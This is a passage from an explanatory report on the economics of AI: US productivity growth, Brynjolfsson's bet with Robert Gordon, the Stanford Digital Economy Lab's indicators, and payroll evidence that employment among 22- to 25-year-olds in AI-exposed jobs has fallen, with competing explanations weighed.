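Brynjolfsson's 2.7% is close to official productivity growth from the end of 2024 to the end of 2025, but well above the growth between the two years' annual averages. Measured by annual averages, productivity growth slowed in 2025, from 3.0% the year before. By either measure, growth was faster than in the 2010s. But the bureau's average since 1947 is 2.2%, so growth in 2025 was a return to normal by postwar standards.

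Quarterly figures have fluctuated since. Productivity grew at an annualized 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). It rose 2.1% over the year to that quarter, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Growth has stayed at its faster pace but has not sped up further.

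### How much of the pickup is due to AI?

Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, wrote the same week as Brynjolfsson that AI was "everywhere except in the incoming macroeconomic data." Slok saw no sign of it in employment, productivity or inflation, or in the profit margins of large companies outside the seven biggest technology firms. He thought AI might or might not follow a J-curve, in which its effects take time to show up. Stephen Brown of Capital Economics disagreed. Output in information and communication technology had risen while employment there fell, which he took as a sign that AI was already contributing a great deal.

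Çakır Melek and Miller (2026), two economists at the Kansas City Fed, looked at whether this pattern extends across the economy. In *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, they found that a few industries account for most of the productivity gains since late 2022. Industries that use more AI have had faster productivity growth, which supports Brown, but differences in AI use explain little of the national improvement.

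Timing also weakens the claim that generative AI caused the pickup. Four Federal Reserve Board economists, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), conclude in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that the pickup probably reflects factors that predate the spread of generative AI, and that generative AI's effect on national productivity looks small so far. They did most of their analysis in June 2026, when most firms still used AI lightly or not at all. They expect large and lasting effects eventually.

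Older, ordinary kinds of automation may also have raised productivity. In the St. Louis Fed's *How Should the Promise of Higher Productivity Growth Change the Reality*, the speaker says that firms have invested heavily in many kinds of automation because labor and other costs rose quickly, and that this is likely a major source of productivity gains since the pandemic. In this account, AI plausibly contributed to the gains but was probably not the only cause.

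People disagree partly because they mean different things by AI. In *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*, Andrew McAfee, Brynjolfsson's co-author and business partner, reports Rock's view that the statistics probably reflect the machine learning of the 2010s and that generative AI is still too new to appear in them. This view fits the Fed economists' dating but is much harder to reconcile with the idea that chatbots and AI agents produced the growth of 2025. The evidence so far favors the older causes.

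It may be too early to tell from national statistics whether a productivity surge has begun. Abdelrahman and Foerster (2026), in *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?*, find no strong evidence of a new era in two standard productivity measures, but they note that the data were similarly mixed early in the surge of the 1990s.

### The bet with Robert Gordon

Brynjolfsson has bet the economist Robert Gordon $400 that productivity growth in private nonfarm business will average more than 1.8% a year from the first quarter of 2020 to the last quarter of 2029. Gordon doubted that productivity would speed up so much and pointed out that the average in the 2010s had been only 1.1%. Brynjolfsson called it "more of a reputational bet" in Marketplace's *Economists are betting on an AI productivity boom* (2025).

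Brynjolfsson is ahead in the bet. Productivity grew by 2.1% a year from the end of 2019 to the second quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026). That period starts one quarter earlier than the bet, but the figure is a close guide to the result so far. Growth of roughly 1.2% a year through 2029 would now be enough for him to win, which is less than the 1.5% a year averaged even in the slow period from 2007 to 2019.

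The terms of the bet don't specify what must cause the growth, so Brynjolfsson could win with little help from AI. He could also win with growth far below what transformative AI would imply, since the 1.8% threshold is below the postwar average.

### The AI Economic Indicators

The lab's AI Economic Indicators are meant to track these questions as new data arrive. They started with three dashboards. The Canaries Dashboard follows employment by age and AI exposure, the Adoption Monitor collects surveys of who uses AI, and the Transformation Tracker monitors national data for signs of explosive growth.

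The tracker, which the lab first called the Takeoff Tracker, builds on a 2021 paper by the Nobel laureate William Nordhaus. Nordhaus asked whether the economy was approaching a "singularity," beyond which improvements in computing and AI would make growth accelerate sharply, and concluded that the singularity was not near. The lab uses three of the six tests he proposed: faster productivity growth, a rising share of income for capital, and a rising share of information technology within capital. It also tracks other measures, including total output, interest rates and energy use, for 12 series in all.

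As of May 2026, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab found no evidence of economic transformation in seven of the 12 series, mild evidence in three and strong evidence in two. Total factor productivity was among the seven, with no break from recent levels. This result counts heavily against the idea that a transformation is already under way, because AI that let the economy produce far more from the same labor and capital should raise this measure.

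Capital's share of income was one of the two series with strong evidence. This share goes to the owners of machines, software and other capital instead of to workers. As in Restrepo's model, it would approach 100% if machines could do nearly all work, so it should rise early in that change. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that workers' share of business output fell to 52.9% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since its records began in 1947.

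But capital's share was rising long before generative AI, and a series that has climbed steadily since 2010 can count as strong evidence on the tracker without any recent acceleration. The lab fits a trend to each series up to 2019, typically starting in 1997. It then simulates the values that would be normal if the series had stayed flat at its 2010 trend level. A recent one-year average that beats at least 80% of the simulations counts as mild evidence, and one that beats 95% counts as strong. The other strong series, software and research as a share of business assets, has also been rising for a long time.

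Some of these scores may be due to chance. If nothing had changed since 2010, each series would still have about a one-in-five chance of scoring mild or strong, so we would expect two or three of the 12 to do so. Five did, but the series often move together, which makes a high count more likely by chance. The lab has found no decisive evidence of transformation.

On July 1, 2026, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) moved real interest rates from neutral to mild, which made the count six, four and two. In theory, people who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, so interest rates rise, but rates also rise for many reasons unrelated to AI. Labor productivity was still rated neutral in July, five months after Brynjolfsson said the harvest had begun. Both judgments can be right, because growth of 2% to 3% is good by the standards of the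 2010s but not unusual in a record that includes the late 1990s.

The Adoption Monitor helps explain why the national effect might still be small, although its survey results conflict. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab notes that two surveys show the share of people using generative AI at work still rising toward 50%, while a third shows a decline. American firms lead in adoption but expect little further increase, whereas firms in Britain, Germany and Australia expect to use more AI. Simple counts of users can also mislead, since they may count someone who asks a chatbot one question a week the same as someone who hands whole projects to AI agents.

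### GDP-B and free digital goods

Even perfect productivity statistics would miss some of the value AI provides. Goods are counted mainly at their market prices, so a free chatbot or online map adds little to GDP, however useful people find it. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors designed GDP-B (the B stands for benefits) to estimate this missing value by asking people how much money they would accept to give up a service for a time.

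If a million people would each want $20 to go without a free chatbot for a month, the chatbot is worth $20 million a month to them. But the amount they ask for depends on what alternatives they have. Someone with three free chatbots would ask very little to give up one, even if losing all three would be a serious nuisance.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab plans to add GDP-B to the Transformation Tracker to cover Nordhaus's test for growth missing from the standard accounts. A large figure would mean that AI had benefited people more than GDP suggests. It would not help Brynjolfsson win his bet with Gordon, which uses the official productivity numbers.

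## Young workers' jobs in payroll records

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen issued the lab's payroll study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, in August 2025 and revised it in August 2026. They find no sign of widespread job losses from AI, but Americans aged 22 to 25 have fallen behind in the occupations where AI could do the most. The title compares these workers to the canaries that miners once took underground because gas affected the birds first.

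### Firms, occupations and exposure scores

The records come from ADP, whose clients employ more than 26 million people in the United States. The economists follow a fixed set of those clients from January 2021 to June 2026, covering 3.5 million to 5 million full-time employees each month. They keep the set fixed so that employees of new ADP clients aren't mistaken for new hires. This also leaves out startups and firms that closed, and the remaining firms are larger than average and have a higher share of workers in AI-exposed jobs than the country as a whole. A second set goes back to January 2018, so the economists can check for trends that began before ChatGPT.

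An occupation's AI exposure score measures how many of its tasks AI could do or speed up. Chandar (2026) explains in *AI and Labor Market Trends* that exposure depends on which tasks a job involves and how well AI can do them. Mathematicians, court reporters and proofreaders are among the most exposed. The study's main scores come from a 2024 paper by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, who used GPT-4 to rate the tasks in a large database of occupations.

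The economists rank the occupations by score and divide them into fifths. Each fifth has the same number of occupations, but the number of workers varies. In the sample behind the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's dashboard, the most exposed fifth has 38.3% of the jobs and the least exposed has 6.4%. The scores describe what AI could do, so two bookkeepers get the same score even if only one works for a firm that uses AI.

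ADP, which helps fund the lab, could review the paper only to keep confidential information out of it. Other economists cannot rerun the analysis because the records are private, but they can download results by occupation and ask for the code.

### The 19% gap

From November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to June 2026, the number of 22- to 25-year-olds working in the two most exposed fifths of jobs fell by about 11%, while the number in the other three fifths grew by about 10%. Young workers' employment in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the less exposed jobs (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81).

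Nearly half of the 19% gap comes from growth in other jobs, so it does not mean that 19% of young workers in exposed jobs lost them. Even if exposed employment had stayed at 100, it would be 9% behind. Growth in other jobs did not quite offset the decline in exposed ones, so total employment in this age group fell by 1.9%. Employment grew in every older group, by as much as 11% for workers aged 35 to 40. Experienced workers in exposed occupations show no comparable gap.

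Earlier versions of the study reported smaller gaps of 13%, with data to July 2025, and 16%, with data to September 2025. They used a different method, which compares groups of occupations inside the same firm in the same month. If a bank cuts all its staff by a tenth, that method attributes none of the cut to AI exposure, because exposed jobs fell no more than the others. On the simpler measure that the economists now use, the gap grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19%.

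The simpler measure needs no modeling choices, but it doesn't remove the effects of trouble at particular firms. When the economists improved how they match job titles to occupations, the within-firm results became less stable. Those results still point to a decline among young workers, but the precision of the estimates depends on which firms the sample includes.

The two methods also differ on when the decline began. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) report that the within-firm decline became statistically significant only in 2024, and that the earlier declines were probably due at least partly to other causes. A later start makes AI a more plausible cause, because few firms were using it much by early 2023. It also means some of the 19%, which is measured from November 2022, probably has nothing to do with AI.

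### Fewer hires, steady pay

Across all ages, employment in the study's sample grew by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. The gap for young workers has opened because firms are hiring fewer of them into exposed jobs. Young workers already in those jobs are not leaving or losing them faster than others, and their departure rate has fallen at least as much as it has for young people in the least exposed jobs.

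Base pay has changed little. Among young new hires, starting pay shows no clear relationship with exposure, although workers of all ages who stayed at the same firm got slightly smaller raises in exposed jobs. The records exclude bonuses, commissions and shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed occupations, so firms could have made pay cuts that the records don't show. Employers may also be slow to change wages, so pay could still adjust.

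The declines are largest in occupations where people use AI for automation. The economists measure this with the Anthropic Economic Index, which sorts conversations with Anthropic's Claude model by occupation and by whether the user hands over a task or works on it with the AI, which the paper calls "complementary usage." Occupations one standard deviation higher on automation had job growth about 10 percentage points lower for workers aged 22 to 25, and about 4 points lower for those aged 26 to 30. Complementary usage had no clear relationship with young people's employment, but it was associated with growth about 2 points higher for workers aged 41 to 49.

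This supports Brynjolfsson's view that how people use AI matters. But the index covers one company's AI, and it shows what users do in general, not ADP's clients specifically. It also mostly covers existing tasks. *The Turing Trap* relied heavily on augmentation that creates new products and new kinds of work, and the economists acknowledge that their measures only partly capture this.

### Codified and tacit knowledge

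The economists hypothesize that AI affects young workers more than older ones in the same occupation because it replaces codified knowledge, which people learn from textbooks and written procedures, and complements tacit knowledge, which they pick up through practice and mentoring. A new graduate has mostly codified knowledge. Young people's employment has grown more slowly in occupations that need more codified knowledge, and experienced workers' employment has grown faster in those that need more tacit knowledge. The second pattern remains statistically significant after controlling for how many workers have degrees, but the first does not, partly because the economists use required education to measure codified knowledge.

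The payroll findings are compatible with the lab's customer-support study, in which novices gained the most from an AI assistant, because that study measured how much people produced once they had a job. If customers don't bring more problems, a support center whose novices each solve more of them needs fewer novices.

The findings about experience are harder to reconcile. The AI assistant helped novices by passing on the habits of the best agents, so it had captured some of the tacit knowledge that AI supposedly cannot copy. If this were the main effect, experienced agents would have lost some of their advantage, but the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's dashboard shows that the number of customer service representatives has fallen among workers up to age 30 and grown among older ones. AI may now handle the simple questions that new agents used to learn on, while older staff deal with the rest,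 but neither study tests this explanation.

### Is AI the cause?

The economists describe their results as correlations and do not claim to have measured AI's effect. They test several other explanations by comparing job growth for workers aged 22 to 25 in the fifths of occupations most and least exposed to AI. The table uses the sample of firms that goes back to 2018.

| What the comparison adjusts for | Gap, percentage points | Standard error |
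|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 | 3.6 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | 4.1 |
| Whether people can do the job from home | −17.3 | 4.0 |
| Share of job ads offering remote work | −15.2 | 4.6 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 | 5.3 |
| Interest rates, remote-work ads and degrees together | −8.0 | 5.7 |

The estimates in the last two rows are less than twice their standard errors, which as a rule of thumb means they could easily be due to chance.

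Fortune (2026) reported that Google economists blamed interest rates, which began rising in March 2022. Adjusting for interest rates barely changes the gap, because the jobs most sensitive to them, such as construction jobs, tend to have low AI exposure. The measure of sensitivity is imperfect because it relies on rate changes before 2020 and does not distinguish young workers from old. But the gap kept growing after rates stopped rising and began to fall, which is hard to explain if rates were the main cause. Others blamed overhiring by technology companies. Excluding computer occupations leaves the gap about the same, and excluding technology firms shrinks it only slightly.

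Apollo economist Torsten Slok attributes weak entry-level hiring to a job market with little hiring or firing. This could produce a gap like the study's, because many exposed jobs require a degree and so depend on hiring people at about 22. In reply, Brynjolfsson and his co-authors point to a similar gap among 18- to 21-year-olds and in jobs that don't require a degree. Brynjolfsson told Fortune that the pattern, whatever it is, is not going away.

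Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler found that remote work explained much of the decline in junior hiring that others had linked to AI, but it explains little in the payroll records. Young people's employment has also grown more slowly in jobs exposed to AI that they cannot do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. When the Stanford economists copied Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could, AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of new hires. The difference may come from the data, since Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job ads. They also defined junior workers by role, whereas the Stanford economists used age.

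Education is a more serious problem, because adjusting for the share of workers with degrees cuts the gap in half, from 18 points to 9. In the sample of firms that starts in 2021, the gap falls from 19 points to 6. Young graduates may be struggling for reasons unrelated to AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. The economists answer that AI's effect could depend on education, because AI is best at the knowledge that colleges teach. In that case, adjusting for education would remove part of AI's effect. They treat 18 and 9 points as the two ends of a range.

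The data cannot cleanly separate the effects of AI exposure and education, because the two overlap so much. At most 35% of workers have degrees in any occupation in the least exposed fifth. Among occupations with few graduates, the most exposed shrank and the least exposed grew, so the education of recent graduates cannot be the whole explanation. But in occupations where most workers have degrees, exposure made much less difference, which weakens the case that AI is to blame for graduates' troubles in particular.

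During the pandemic, young people's employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed, peaking in mid-2020. Their relative employment has since fallen by about 30 points. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the pandemic rise, which was gone by about November 2022, when ChatGPT was released. The economists therefore argue that the remaining 17 points need another explanation. This is a good answer to the claim that exposed jobs are simply returning to normal, but it doesn't rule out some other lasting change. The economists themselves name remote work and pandemic schooling as possible causes.

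### A smaller gap in the national survey

The study's results may also not hold for the whole country. From 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13.2 points in the ADP records but only 2.2 points, and possibly zero, in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey.

The two sources give similar results in professional, information and financial services, with a gap of 23 points in the ADP records and 21 in the survey. They differ most in education, health care and public administration. In those sectors, the survey shows young people's employment growing about 25 points faster in the most exposed jobs than in the least exposed, while the ADP records show it growing 7 points more slowly.

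Brynjolfsson and his co-authors reply that the Census Bureau changed the 2024 survey's weights to account for immigration, and that the bureau advises against comparing totals across years. Without the weights, the survey's gap is 4.7 points, still far below ADP's. Brynjolfsson's team also worries that young people may have found similar work at firms outside its sample. The evidence for a large decline is therefore good in a few office-based industries but weak for the economy as a whole.

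### What other researchers find

The most direct test would compare firms that adopt AI with firms that don't. The Stanford economists cannot do this because ADP hides the firms' names. They do find that young workers' employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI has fallen furthest, by about 19%, in the states where people use Claude most. But states that adopt AI early probably differ in other ways that affect hiring.

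Two other teams have compared firms, with conflicting results. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's summaries, Seyed Mahdi Hosseini Maasoum and Guy Lichtinger found that junior employment in the United States fell sharply at firms that adopted AI, relative to firms that didn't, while senior employment hardly changed. Firms' ads for junior jobs also began to leave out tasks that AI can do. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found the same age pattern in Denmark, but it was no stronger at firms that encouraged staff to use AI.

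The Danish result is weaker evidence against AI as the cause than it may seem. Encouraging staff to use a chatbot is a much smaller step than redesigning work around AI. Effects can also spread between firms. If one company uses AI to win customers from a rival, the rival may stop hiring juniors too, and a comparison of the two would miss this. The American result may overstate AI's effect, because firms choose whether to adopt AI, and those already planning to cut junior staff may be the most likely to adopt it.

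The Yale Budget Lab, a policy research center, found little relationship between AI exposure and total employment. This fits the payroll study, which also finds no economy-wide losses. Workers aged 22 to 25 hold about 7% of the jobs in the dashboard's sample, and a little over half of them were in exposed occupations. An 11% fall in those young workers' exposed jobs therefore removes only about 0.5% of all jobs, which would be hard to see in a national total.

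Studies of new graduates also disagree. In *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), Census Bureau researchers found that initial employment had fallen by 5 percentage points among graduates with the most AI-exposed majors. These graduates' earnings had fallen by 13%, partly because they had moved into lower-paying industries. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026, even after counting people who wanted a job but were not looking. They found some link between unemployment and remote work.

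Both could be right if graduates who miss out on an exposed job take a worse one instead of going without work. Their unemployment would then stay low while their earnings fell. This would also explain why the payroll study finds so little change in pay. It tracks what each kind of job pays, so it would miss the lower earnings of someone who wanted to be a programmer but took a job in a shop.

### Brynjolfsson's outlook and the latest figures

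In its headline on Brynjolfsson's August 2026 interview, Slashdot called an "AI Job Apocalypse" unlikely, which is a stronger claim about the future than his research makes. The same month, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) wrote in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* that they do not know whether the patterns they found "will accelerate, stabilize, or reverse." In the McKinsey podcast *Is the AI productivity story at a turning point?*, Brynjolfsson recalls a Stanford senior asking, "Is my generation doomed?" He took the question seriously but thinks companies have more to gain from redesigning work than from replacing workers.

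In *Canaries Dashboard*, Richardson reports that jobs with high AI exposure grew by 0.1% from a year earlier in July 2026, while the least exposed jobs grew by 1.1%. Among workers aged 22 to 25, highly exposed jobs fell by 3%, the 34th monthly decline in a row, and the least exposed jobs were flat.

The employment gap between young workers in the most and least exposed jobs was growing more slowly than before. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab calculated that, from November 2022 to April 2026, young people's employment shrank by 3.8% a year in the most exposed jobs and grew by 2.0% a year in the least exposed, a difference of nearly 6 points a year, compared with 3 points in the year to July.

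Young women have done worse than young men, but AI exposure may not be the main reason. In the dashboard's October 21, 2026 update, employment in the most exposed jobs had fallen over the past year by 5.4% for women aged 22 to 25 and by 3.1% for men the same age. But women also did worse in the least exposed jobs, where their employment had fallen by 3.6% while men's had grown by 1.1%.

The gap may also be spreading to slightly older workers. Richardson reported that in July, employment of 26- to 30-year-olds was down 2.1% from a year earlier in highly exposed jobs and up 1.8% in the least exposed. That 3.9-point gap is larger than the one for 22- to 25-year-olds. Someone who was 24 when ChatGPT came out is now in the older group, so some of the decline may reflect people whom firms did not hire a few years ago.
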